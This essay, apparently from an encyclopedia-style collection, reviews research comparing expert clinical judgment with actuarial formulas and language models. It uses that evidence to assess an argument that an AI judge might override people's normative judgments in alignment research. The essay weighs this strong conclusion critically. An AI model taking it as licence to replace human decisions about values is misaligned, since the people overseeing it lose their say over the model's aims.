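# Clinical versus actuarial judgment as a precedent for overriding expert human judgment

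## The clinician, the formula and the argument from analogy

Clinical versus actuarial prediction is a controversy in psychology over how best to make a forecast from facts about a person. The clinical method relies on an experienced person's judgment of the facts, while the actuarial method applies a fixed rule, such as a points table or an equation. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, and in most comparisons the rule has done as well as the experts or better, yet experts have mostly continued to trust their own judgment. This record can also serve as a precedent. If trained people misjudge how good their predictions are, people in general may misjudge how good their moral and philosophical judgments are, which would weaken the case for reserving such judgments for humans.

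The earliest comparison concerned parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to find out which facts about a prisoner were associated with success after release. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 facts, including his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

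Suppose a man with four points comes before the board. He is contrite and has a job waiting, and the members are sure he will stay out of trouble. The table puts him in a group in which about three in four men went back to crime. The board has to release him or hold him, so it can't follow both predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996) make the same point about a dental school in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. If an equation forecasts that an applicant will do well, and the dean's committee forecasts from the same facts that he will do poorly, the school can't resolve the conflict by saying it uses both methods, because it has to admit him or turn him away. Over the years, the committee could learn from the equation, and a statistician could add to the equation whatever the committee had found telling.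 That would help with later applicants, but the school would still have to choose between the two forecasts for this one.

In practice, parole boards follow the person who met the prisoner. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a follow-up of Pennsylvania's parole system, where interviewers saw 1,035 prisoners between October 1977 and May 1978. The board made final decisions in 743 cases and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. Within a year, about a quarter of the men on parole had failed, by committing a crime, absconding or breaking the terms of their release. The interviewers had rated each man's prospects and the risk he posed, and the highest correlation between any rating and any of these outcomes was .06, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A model with three variables (type of offence,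 number of convictions, and breaches of prison rules in the last year inside) reached .22, which Dawes and colleagues call very modest. The comparison may be a little unfair to the interviewers. Their recommendations decided who got out, so the men they rated worst were mostly never released and couldn't be counted, which tends to shrink a correlation. Even so, .06 is very low for ratings made by the people who in effect decided who was released.

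### Collecting facts and combining them

In this literature, *clinical judgment* means combining information informally, in one's head, to reach a prediction or decision. The term covers parole boards and admissions committees as well as psychiatrists. The *actuarial method* combines the information by a fixed rule based on recorded relations between the data and the outcome, as an insurer's tables do. *Mechanical prediction* is broader and covers any prediction made by a fixed, fully specified rule, whether or not the rule came from outcome records. Recht gives the example of an income threshold for a tax credit, which is a mechanical rule that involves no statistics.

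Expert opinion settled which facts counted in a man's favour in Burgess's table, so adding them up was by itself only mechanical. The method became actuarial once Burgess had recorded how many men at each score went on to fail. The difference will matter for moral questions, where writing down a fixed rule is easy enough but saying what records would make it actuarial is much harder.

Both definitions concern how a judge combines facts and leave open where the facts come from. Grove and Lloyd (2006), in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, call this distinction between gathering and combining data crucial. A psychologist can weigh test scores informally, and a clerk can enter an interviewer's impressions into an equation, but the distinction is easy to miss because the dispute looks like one between test scores and interviews. A scale that Wittman published in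 1941 to predict how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock combined 30 items, none of them test scores. Some were purely psychiatrists' impressions, such as whether the patient's character was more anal or more oral.

An expert can be good at noticing considerations and bad at weighing them. Paul Meehl's 1954 book, which Pollock excerpts at length in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, includes a study in which skilled case readers rated several fairly complex factors from a first interview. A crude formula that combined their ratings correlated .52 with the outcome in new cases. The readers' own overall predictions from the same interviews had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. So the precedent, where it holds, counts against people's ability to weigh considerations, but mostly not against their ability to notice them. Anyone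 who applies it to ethics should presumably apply that limit too.

### Meehl's question

Meehl, who died in 2003, was an American psychologist. *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (Lilienfeld and Waller, 2021) surveys his work, which ranged from personality assessment and the causes of schizophrenia to the faults of significance testing. According to Recht, Meehl became interested in psychology as a boy through Freud's school, then found himself among strict behaviourists with no patience for Freud at the University of Minnesota. *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* grew out of lectures he gave in 1947 on the middle ground between Freudians and behaviourists, and he had trouble finding a publisher for it.

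The book addresses the narrow question of whether an actuarial rule or clinical judgment forecasts more accurately, given a fixed body of data about a person and a short list of possible outcomes. According to Recht, Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

Even the narrow question was contentious, since many psychologists doubted that statistics had any bearing on an individual. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because he is certain either to reoffend or not to, depending on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the same complaint in medicine by observing that if each patient is unique, a doctor's memory of earlier patients is no guide either. Grove and Meehl reply with the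 example of a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver that has five of its six chambers loaded and a revolver that has only one loaded. Although the prisoner will play only once, the odds give him a compelling reason to choose the second revolver.

Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts, and in all but one the actuarial predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. Nearly all the studies dealt with predicting one of three things (success in training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis), and Meehl declined to endorse a broader generalisation that another psychologist, Theodore Sarbin, had drawn.

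He also set ground rules for a fair comparison, and Dawes and colleagues single out two as the most important. The clinician and the formula should have the same data, and the formula should be judged only on cases that weren't used to derive it. An equation fitted to one group picks up accidents of that group along with anything real, so it does worse on the next group. The case readers' formula, for example, fell from a correlation of .62 on its original sample to the .52 on new cases. Sarbin's study followed the second rule. To predict the grades of 162 Minnesota freshmen, he had a clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation derived from an earlier sample.

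Researchers have often broken the rule about equal data, nearly always by giving the clinician more. Sarbin's counsellors had the clerk's two numbers plus personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. The extra information cannot explain a clinician's defeat, but it may explain a win, and a formula that included it might have won instead. Grove and Meehl found no study in which the formula had more data than the clinician.

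Grove and Meehl also required both sides to predict the same cases, so their review left out comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgment. Burgess's psychiatrists could pass over hard cases by classifying a man as doubtful, while the table gave a forecast for everyone.

All of this presupposes an *outcome measure*: the recorded result against which one scores the predictions. Psychologists call it the criterion. It should be an *independent check*, that is, a way of finding out whether a judgment was correct that does not rely on further judgments of the same kind. A return to prison comes fairly close. Wittman's study did not, because a staff meeting decided how well each patient had responded to treatment, and an earlier staff conference had made the predictions. Grove and Meehl infer that some of the staff's expectations leaked into the verdicts and flattered their score. (The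 scale beat them anyway.)

Two ways of scoring predictions come up constantly. The *hit rate* is the share of cases predicted correctly. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that are correct, so a calibrated judge is right in 80 per cent of the judgments made with 80 per cent confidence. Neither is enough alone, because an interviewer can score well on either without being able to tell a parole board which men are more likely to fail. About three quarters of the Pennsylvania parolees succeeded, so an interviewer who predicted success for every man would have had a hit rate of about 75 per cent, and one who gave every man a 75 per cent chance of success would have been almost perfectly calibrated.

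### The argument in five steps

A *normative judgment* is a judgment about what is right, good or worth pursuing, as distinct from what is or will be the case. The parole decision contains one. The table can supply the figure of three in four, but whether that risk justifies another year in prison is a further question, and no tally of past parolees answers it. The argument from analogy starts from the forecasting half of such decisions and ends at the other half:

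1. Formulas match or beat experts at prediction, even when the experts know more.
2. Experts do not notice this. They stay confident, and they avoid the formula when they could use it.
3. The causes of their failure also operate when people make normative judgments.
4. A mechanical or AI judge that is more reliable than people on normative questions exists, or somebody can build one.
5. So people's confidence in their own normative judgment is no reason to reserve such questions for people.

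The first two steps are claims about recorded behaviour, and psychologists have gathered a great deal of evidence on both. The analogy rests on the third step, which depends on why experts do badly. If it is partly because they weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, moral judgment probably has the same problem. Other difficulties seem specific to forecasting. Dawes and colleagues mention the old friends a parolee happens to meet in his first days out of jail, and a judgment about whether a punishment is just does not obviously depend on that sort of luck.

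The lack of an outcome measure matters most at step 4, because "more reliable" in the parole studies meant closer to what the parolees went on to do. Steps 1 to 3 would be enough to discredit confidence as a credential. But if no better judge is available, people still decide the questions by default, however little their confidence is worth.

The argument now matters in practice because AI systems do a growing share of alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Many plans for that research give the technical work to machines and leave questions of value to people. One natural defence of this division is that people can trust their own judgment about values in a way they cannot yet trust a machine's. The parole interviewers had the same kind of trust in their own judgment. Formulas can also handle a wider range of problems than in Meehl's day. As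 Recht points out, Meehl's question only ever applied to machine-readable data, and language models can now process detailed patient records that would once have needed a clinician.

### Less confident, or overruled

This argument is used to support two different conclusions. The weak one is that people should be less confident in their normative judgments. The strong one is that a machine should *override* them, meaning that its verdict should replace theirs rather than inform it. For example, a parole board that looks at the points table before it votes is taking advice, but it is overridden if it must hold every man with fewer than five points, whatever its members think of him.

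The weak conclusion needs only the first three steps, and it is compatible with people deciding everything. Once the Pennsylvania interviewers learned of the .06, they had reason to doubt their ratings whether or not anybody had a better method. The strong conclusion also needs step 4 and an unlisted premise, that the more reliable judge should decide. That premise is hard to resist for a forecast of reoffending. It is much easier to resist for the question of what a society should aim at, because people may think that decision is theirs to make even if they make it worse than something else would. Step 5 falls between the two conclusions because it removes only one of the reasons for leaving normative questions to people.

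Some writers do accept the strong conclusion for prediction. The philosophers Bishop and Trout hold that experts with high-stakes cases would sometimes do better to follow a formula simple enough for a bright child to work out. Meehl came close to this at the end of his book, in a passage that Recht quotes. When a clinician protests that this case is different, or that he is surer this time, Meehl would count how often the clinician has been right when he felt that way, and ignore him if the actuarial table has still done better. Meehl thus makes overruling the clinician conditional on a count that somebody could actually carry out.

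## What the comparisons of experts with formulas found

Researchers have made the kind of counts Meehl asked for, in parole, university admissions, psychiatry, medicine and hiring. The results generally support step 1 of the argument, that formulas match or beat experts even when the experts know more. But the margins are often small, and experts did better in a few comparisons.

### Parole, grades and diagnosis

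Burgess compared his points table with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. According to Recht, the psychiatrists sorted 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois board into likely parole violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. The first psychiatrist's forecasts that a man was unlikely to violate were right 85 per cent of the time, and the second's 80 per cent. Their forecasts of violations were right less often, 30 per cent of the time for the first psychiatrist and 51 per cent for the second. Burgess forecast success for any man with at least ten favourable factors and failure for the rest. His forecasts of success were right 86 per cent of the time and his forecasts of failure 51 per cent.

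So the table did about as well as whichever psychiatrist was better at each kind of forecast, and it didn't skip the doubtful cases. Grove and Meehl describe the study differently. They report 3,000 parolees from three prisons, three psychiatrists, and a slight lead for the psychiatrists in predicting success. In both accounts, the table's main advantage was in predicting failure. The table and the psychiatrists were much closer in accuracy than the table's extremes suggest.

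Burgess also tested the table on the same men who had supplied its failure rates, which Meehl's ground rules forbid. Grove and Meehl think this did little harm. The sample was large, and Burgess had chosen the factors beforehand and weighted them equally, so chance was unlikely to have inflated the table's accuracy much. According to Schuessler's history of parole prediction, the criminologists Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck objected to the equal weights in 1930, arguing that some factors distinguish violators from other men much better than others do. If they were right, the psychiatrists were compared with only a fairly crude formula.

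In Sarbin's study, a clerk's equation predicted the women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and the men's grades better. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies, gives the correlations between forecasts and grades. For the women they were .70 for the equation and .69 for the counsellors, and for the men .45 and .35. Wittman's electroshock scale had a much larger advantage. It put about 81 per cent of 343 patients in the right one of five outcome categories, compared with about 45 per cent for the psychiatric staff, according to figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce.

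Lewis Goldberg's 1965 study, *Diagnosticians vs. Diagnostic Signs*, used a task on which Meehl had expected skilled clinicians to outperform formulas. The judges had to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long true-or-false questionnaire scored on separate scales. Clinicians believed that the meaning of a high score on one scale depended on the scores on the others, which an equation that only added and subtracted would miss. Goldberg tried many formulas, and the best was a very simple one that adds the scores on three scales (lie, paranoia and schizophrenia), subtracts two others (hysteria and psychasthenia, an old term for obsessive anxiety), and labels the patient psychotic if the result is 45 or more.

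On 861 new profiles, the rule was right 70 per cent of the time. The 29 judges, who ranged from novices to experienced psychologists, averaged 62 per cent, and the best of them reached 67. Goldberg later reused their judgments in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) to test formulas fitted to the judges themselves. An eight-point lead is respectable for so simple a rule, but the outcome measure has a weakness, because each patient's "true" condition was the hospital diagnosis, which other clinicians had made. The rule was therefore better at predicting clinicians' diagnoses, but concluding that it was better at detecting psychosis requires a further assumption.

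Hillel Einhorn's *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972) doesn't have that problem, because the outcome was how long patients lived. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated several features of each slide, then the overall severity of the disease. All the patients had died, so Einhorn knew their survival times. The overall ratings had almost no relation to survival, and some of the correlations ran in the wrong direction. But an equation that combined the pathologists' ratings of the separate features did predict survival. The pathologists had recognized the relevant information in the slides but lost it when they combined it into an overall rating. Meehl's case readers had done much the same with their first interviews.

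### Pooling the studies

The better evidence for step 1 comes from attempts to gather every comparison, since anyone can pick striking examples. The largest is *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues. According to an earlier account of the project by Grove and Meehl, it covered English-language studies since the 1920s that dealt with health or human behaviour. The researchers found 136 such studies, containing 617 comparisons of a human prediction with a mechanical one. Many studies had several judges and several formulas, so the researchers took the median of all the differences within a study as its result. This prevented one lucky formula or one inept clinician from deciding the result.

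Hit rates and correlations can't be averaged together directly, so the researchers converted both to a common scale. The converted value of a hit rate *p* is arcsin √*p*. They subtracted the clinician's converted value from the formula's, and a difference of at least 0.1 in either direction counted as a win for the method with the higher value. If the clinician is right half the time, which converts to 0.785, the formula needs 0.885 to win, or a hit rate of just under 60 per cent. For correlations, a formula would need about .57 to beat a clinician's .50.

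By that standard, 63 studies favoured the mechanical method, 65 came out about equal, and 8 favoured the clinicians. Over most of the range of clinician accuracy, a method had to lead by seven to ten percentage points to be favoured. Recht's figure of roughly five points is enough only where the clinician was already right about 90 per cent of the time. One side could therefore be several points ahead in a study counted as equal. The gap between Goldberg's rule and his average judge, 0.085 on the converted scale, would have counted as a tie.

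On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate. When Grove and colleagues analysed the studies in other ways, the share that clearly favoured clinicians ranged from 6 to 16 per cent. The type of judge, their training and their years of experience made little difference. Clinicians did worse relative to the mechanical predictions when the data included an interview, although many clinicians regard the interview as their best source.

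The researchers had hoped to find areas in which clinicians do better, but the eight exceptions came from no single field or profession and had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance, combined with the extra information that clinicians had in most of the studies. That is plausible, although eight studies are too few to reveal a small area of real expertise if one exists.

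In *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) considered only mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies spanning 56 years. The most rigorous of these yielded 48 comparisons, in which statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate. Recht reports that 52 per cent of the comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38 per cent were about equal and 10 per cent favoured the clinician. The size of the advantage varied with the kind of prediction, the type of formula and the amount of information available. The overall result is very close to what Grove and colleagues had found, but the two collections overlap and so aren't independent confirmations.

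Both reviews deal mostly with patients and offenders. Kuncel and colleagues looked at hiring and university admissions instead, where they found 25 samples in 17 studies. Their results are average correlations with what the person went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Mechanical combination | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
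| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The experts generally knew the jobs and organisations well, and they often had more information about the applicant than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a firm hiring three applicants in ten loses about a quarter of the potential benefit of its selection system by relying on informal judgment.

Equations usually lose accuracy on new cases, and the researchers corrected for this in two ways. Under the stricter correction, the formula lost its lead on two of the five outcomes but did not fall behind the experts on any. Some of the samples are tiny. The near-tie in the last row is based on expert judgments of only 161 students. In one of the three studies behind it, the experts clearly did better than the formula, with faculty ratings of 38 students reaching .74 against the formula's .54.

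### Ties, defeats and ageing formulas

Nearly half of the studies in the largest review were ties, so step 1 relies heavily on the word "match". Grove and Meehl think that ties should count for the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl once calculated that a case conference in a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. The lower cost is a good reason for a hospital to use the formula, but it has no bearing on how well the staff judge. A tie is still some evidence against the staff's judgment, because they usually had all the formula's information and more. Either the additional facts were worthless or the staff failed to benefit from them.

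The comparisons also cover only questions for which the experimenter supplied the possible answers, such as whether a man will reoffend or whether a patient is psychotic or neurotic. The judge picked an answer or gave a number. Meehl limited his claim to such questions. Much of a doctor's work is thinking of explanations nobody has suggested yet, and the classic studies did not test that. Ethical problems often require similar thinking. Deciding what a hospital owes a dying patient is hard partly because the options are not obvious, so step 1 carries over more easily to choices where somebody has already laid out the options.

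In intensive care, experts predicted deaths more accurately than formulas did. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 studies that compared physicians with scoring systems in predicting, within a day of admission, which patients would die. It measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is higher the better a forecaster distinguishes patients who will die from those who will live. The physicians' ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08).

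That result is a counter-example to the idea that clinicians have no area in which they excel, but it may have a special explanation. Doctors at the bedside see things that a standard score leaves out. They also decide with the family whether to continue life support, and a doctor who expects a patient to die may be readier to stop it. The forecast would then help cause the death it predicts, so the outcome would not be a fully independent check. Both methods were only moderately accurate, and the review concludes that neither is of much use for decisions on the first day.

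A formula can become less accurate when conditions change. A hiring equation, for example, may keep giving weight to a skill that the job no longer requires. Kuncel and colleagues say they know of no documented case in which such a change made experts more accurate than the formula. They argue that the qualities of a good manager have been fairly stable for decades, and that a weighted sum predicts nearly as well when its weights are somewhat off, unless a factor that used to help begins to hurt. Grove and Meehl make a similar argument about using a formula in a new clinic. If it beat clinicians elsewhere by 20 per cent, it would still be ahead after losing 10 per cent in the move, and the local clinicians also learned from other patients.

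This defence works better for rankings than for probabilities. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, followed several models over nine years of hospital admissions. The models stayed about as good at telling high-risk from low-risk patients, but they increasingly overstated the risk. Similarly, a parole board using an ageing table might still know which prisoners were the worst risks, but the three-in-four figure it relied on to deny release could be out of date.

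### Objections to the contest

Robert Holt, a psychologist who argued with Meehl's side for decades, thought many of the early comparisons were unfair. In *Clinical and Statistical Prediction* (1958), he pointed out that the statistician had usually studied the outcome, chosen predictors to suit it and refined the formula on past cases. The clinician often had to forecast something unfamiliar, such as success in a training course, from tests someone else had chosen. Holt called this naive clinical prediction. He wanted the comparisons to include clinicians who prepared as carefully as the statisticians and then made the final judgment themselves.

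Holt's complaint is justified for some of the early studies. It fits the later evidence less well, because the assessors in the hiring studies knew the jobs, and across the 136 studies experience made almost no difference. Leonard Rorer and Goldberg also trained judges for the psychosis task, giving them 300 new profiles with the correct diagnosis on the back of each and continuing until they had made 4,000 practice judgments. None reached the rule's 70 per cent.

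Drew Westen and Joel Weinberger argue in *When Clinical Description Becomes Statistical Prediction* (2004) that clinicians' impressions of a patient can be reliable and informative if the clinicians record them on a well-designed rating scale, so that a researcher can combine them statistically. Meehl's side can accept nearly all of this, since Wittman's scale and Einhorn's equation both used experts' impressions. The argument doesn't undermine the evidence against experts' overall judgments.

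Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist who studies rules of thumb, challenges another assumption, that intuition must lose because it ignores information. *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (Gigerenzer, Todd and colleagues, 1999) includes a contest across 20 data sets to predict which of two things scored higher, such as which of two cities had more homeless people. One heuristic was to check cues from most to least reliable and decide on the first that separated the two. It was right about 71 per cent of the time on new data, compared with about 68 per cent for multiple regression. A computer applied the heuristic the same way each time, which makes it mechanical prediction in Meehl's sense. People may well use such rules, but experts working unaided may apply them unevenly, so the result counts against complicated formulas much more than it supports those experts.

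Gary Klein's objection is stronger. He studied fire commanders, who size up a burning building in seconds and often act well without comparing options. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was far more sceptical of intuition, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) the two tried to find out where they disagreed. They concluded that intuition can be skilled when the environment has stable regularities and the person gets enough practice, with prompt feedback, to learn them. Forecasting how a stranger will behave over several years meets neither condition.

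On that view, the comparisons favor formulas partly because of the tasks chosen, and parole interviewers' low score is not evidence that firefighters judge poorly. This limits the scope of step 1 but doesn't refute it. Anyone applying these results to another kind of judgment has to show that it resembles parole decisions more than firefighting, and the experts' general standing or intelligence isn't enough to determine that.

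A clinician could also accept that formulas do better on average but claim to be an exception. Grove and Meehl answer with a hypothetical example. If 20 studies tested five clinicians each, and only one or two of the hundred beat the formula, a clinician who expects to beat it is claiming to be in the top one or two per cent. Some clinicians may be that good, but they can know it only by keeping a record of their own hits and misses, which few people do. The best judge in any study may also have been lucky, since nobody picked that judge out in advance and tested him again.

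### Language models against doctors and forecasters

Recent comparisons replace the formula with a language model, which can read a case history and propose a diagnosis without being given a list to choose from. These comparisons go beyond Meehl's question by also testing open-ended work. Language models also differ from the older formulas because they may answer the same question differently on a second try, whereas Grove and Meehl required a mechanical method to give exactly reproducible predictions.

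Microsoft researchers Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) reported the most lopsided result in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system began with a short description of the patient, asked questions and ordered tests, and then named a diagnosis. A system built on OpenAI's o3 model was right in about 80 per cent of cases, while the 21 practising physicians averaged 20 per cent.

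The patients and their final diagnoses were real, but the encounter was partly artificial. If a requested test result was not in the published case, another model made up a plausible one. The doctors were generalists who could not search for information or consult a colleague, though they normally would with a patient this puzzling. Journals also choose such cases because they are unusual, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy in ordinary practice.

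Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice in *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, which they expanded in 2025 with a study of a Boston emergency department. They gave OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians the written records of randomly chosen real patients at three points in the visit. At triage, when the records contained the least information, the model named the correct diagnosis or something very close in about two thirds of cases, and the physicians did so in about half. Other physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model, so the outcome measure depended partly on clinical judgment. Neither the model nor the two physicians saw the patients, which removes the advantage that may explain the result in intensive care.

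Google's system AMIE also did better than doctors, but its patients were actors. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues had AMIE and 20 primary care physicians hold text consultations based on 159 scenarios. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation. Many of those aspects, such as empathy and quality of explanation, can't be checked against an outcome, so a high rating on them shows only that specialists liked the answers. Doctors also rarely consult by text, and the format probably favored AMIE.

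Forecasts of public events allow a cleaner test, since the answer is unknown when the forecast is made but anyone can check it later. *ForecastBench*, by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), tests language models and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, on questions about future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

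In October 2025, superforecasters were ahead of the best listed model, GPT-4.5, on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. After an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, where lower is better. Superforecasters are unusual experts, because they keep score of their own predictions and get prompt feedback on many of them. Their lead was also shrinking, and the institute projected from the trend that models would match them towards the end of 2026.

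## Why simple formulas do better than experts

Whether step 3 of the argument holds depends on what makes experts forecast badly. Psychologists have proposed three main causes. Experts judge the same facts differently on different occasions, give facts the wrong weight, and hold false beliefs about which facts matter or whether a fact is a good or a bad sign. Any fixed formula avoids the first problem because it always gives the same answer for the same data. It avoids the other two only if its weights are better than the expert's.

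### The lens model equation

An equation from the 1960s separates these causes. It builds on the work of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who compared the facts available to a judge to a lens. A parole interviewer can't see a man's future, only cues such as his age, his convictions and his conduct in prison. Researchers fit two weighted sums to the same cues. One reproduces the judge's ratings as closely as possible, and the other does the same for the outcomes. In its simple form, the equation is

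judge's accuracy = *G* × *Re* × *Rs*

Accuracy here means the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcomes. *G* measures how closely the judge's weighting matches the best weighting, as the correlation between the two weighted sums. *Re* measures how predictable the outcome is, as the correlation between the best weighted sum and the outcomes. *Rs* measures how consistent the judge is, by how closely the judge's weighted sum reproduces the actual ratings.

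Suppose a parole board's interviewer weights the cues nearly as well as possible (*G* = 0.9) but applies those weights inconsistently (*Rs* = 0.7), in a task where the best weighted sum correlates 0.6 with the outcome. His accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.38. If the board replaces him with the weighted sum that best fits his ratings, the weights stay the same but *Rs* becomes 1, and accuracy rises to 0.54. The best possible weights would raise it only to 0.60.

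The formula improves much less on an interviewer whose weights are badly wrong. With *G* = 0.2, accuracy is 0.08 for the person and 0.12 for the formula. Because the formula applies the same weights every time, it removes random error but repeats the interviewer's misjudgment in every case. If *G* were negative because the interviewer mistook bad signs for good ones, the formula would do worse than he did.

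The simple form leaves out any skill that a weighted sum can't express. The full equation adds the term *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²), where *C* is the correlation between the part of the ratings and the part of the outcomes that their respective weighted sums don't explain. *C* is positive when the judge notices a real pattern among the cues or uses a telling fact that the researchers didn't record. Such a judge would have an *Rs* below 1 even if he were perfectly consistent, so a low *Rs* isn't always a fault.

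### Formulas fitted to the judge

A *model of the judge* is a formula fitted to an expert's past judgments rather than to outcomes. Using it in place of the expert is known as judgmental bootstrapping. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) traces the idea to Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, who suggested in 1923 that a linear model could show what was on a corn judge's mind.

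Goldberg built such models for the 29 judges who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their questionnaire scores. He fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each judge's ratings, without using the hospital diagnoses, and then compared the accuracy of judge and model against those diagnoses. Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the judge they were based on. The gains were small. The average correlation with the diagnoses was .28 for the judges and .31 for the models. When Goldberg fitted the models on a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the judges in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

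The equation shows where the gain came from. For the typical judge, *G* was .68, *Re* was .46 and *Rs* was .77, which multiply to about .24. The extra term adds roughly .04, so the clinicians had a little of the skill at reading patterns that they claimed. The models lost that .04 but gained about .07 from consistency.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered lens model results on 259 tasks from 78 papers. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, and their outcomes were much more predictable than parole outcomes. On average, *G* was .81, *Re* .79 and *Rs* .80. The judges' mean accuracy was .55. Models of the judges would have reached .64, but Karelaia and Hogarth calculated that figure from the lens model equation rather than testing the models on new cases.

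In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, *C* averaged .17 for experts and .03 for novices, so the experts were probably using some real information that the researchers' cues had missed, though not enough to make them more accurate than their models. Dawes and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say that only the part of a judgment that a weighted sum can reproduce is related to the outcome.

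Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby asked 43 loan officers to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios that the officers had requested. The officers were right 74 per cent of the time and their models 72 per cent. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. He rescaled them and refitted the models, and 72 per cent of the models now beat their officers. The winner therefore depended on how the analyst prepared the data, and without the bankruptcy records nobody could have confirmed which preparation was better. (Dawes adds that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, was right 80 per cent of the time.)

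Random error also shrinks when people pool their judgments. The average judgment of Goldberg's 29 judges correlated .35 with the diagnoses, which was better than the typical model, while a model fitted to that average correlated .33. Pooling takes a lot of work, because every clinician has to judge every case. But a panel can remove much of the inconsistency while leaving the decision with people, which matters for the argument from analogy.

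Of the reasons experts do worse than formulas, inconsistency applies most easily to normative judgment. Suppose a judge gives a harsher sentence on Monday than she would give for the same offence on Friday. Unless something relevant has changed, at least one of the sentences is wrong, and a critic can say so without knowing what the right sentence is. Experiments have found that moral judgments can be inconsistent in this way too.

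### Equal weights and random weights

Dawes at first thought that models of judges succeed because they extract the judge's sound principles and leave out the effects of headaches and boredom. He withdrew that explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). He had asked a research assistant to build 10,000 linear models for each set of data, choosing the weights at random and fixing only the direction in which each factor counted. Dawes and Corrigan published the results in 1974, and Dawes reprinted them five years later. The table gives average correlations with the outcome, and the last column gives those for weights fitted to outcomes and then tested on new cases.

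| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

On average, random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better. So the models succeeded mostly because they added up sensible factors the same way every time, and the judges' sense of how much each factor mattered contributed little.

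Dawes called a linear model *improper* if its weights were chosen by some method other than fitting them to outcomes. Such models do well because random errors in the factors partly cancel when a formula adds the factors up. For example, if two unrelated factors each correlate .30 with an outcome, their sum correlates .42 with it. The exact weights matter less. If two factors are on a common scale, and one formula counts the first double while another counts the second double, the formulas' predictions correlate .80 when the factors are unrelated, and .93 when the factors correlate .50 with each other, as grades and test scores might.

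Equal weights can beat weights fitted to outcomes, because fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the original sample. Dawes estimates that fitted weights can need as many as 15 or 20 cases per factor to do better. The faculty ratings covered only 111 students, and equal weights predicted them with a correlation of .48, compared with .38 for fitted weights.

A simple formula can predict well even if it doesn't match how the outcome is determined. In one laboratory study, experimenters assigned values to drawings of ellipses by a formula that multiplied size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs. People who learned the task with feedback after every trial reached a correlation of .84 with the true values, and models of their judgments reached .89. Adding the three measurements gave a correlation of .97.

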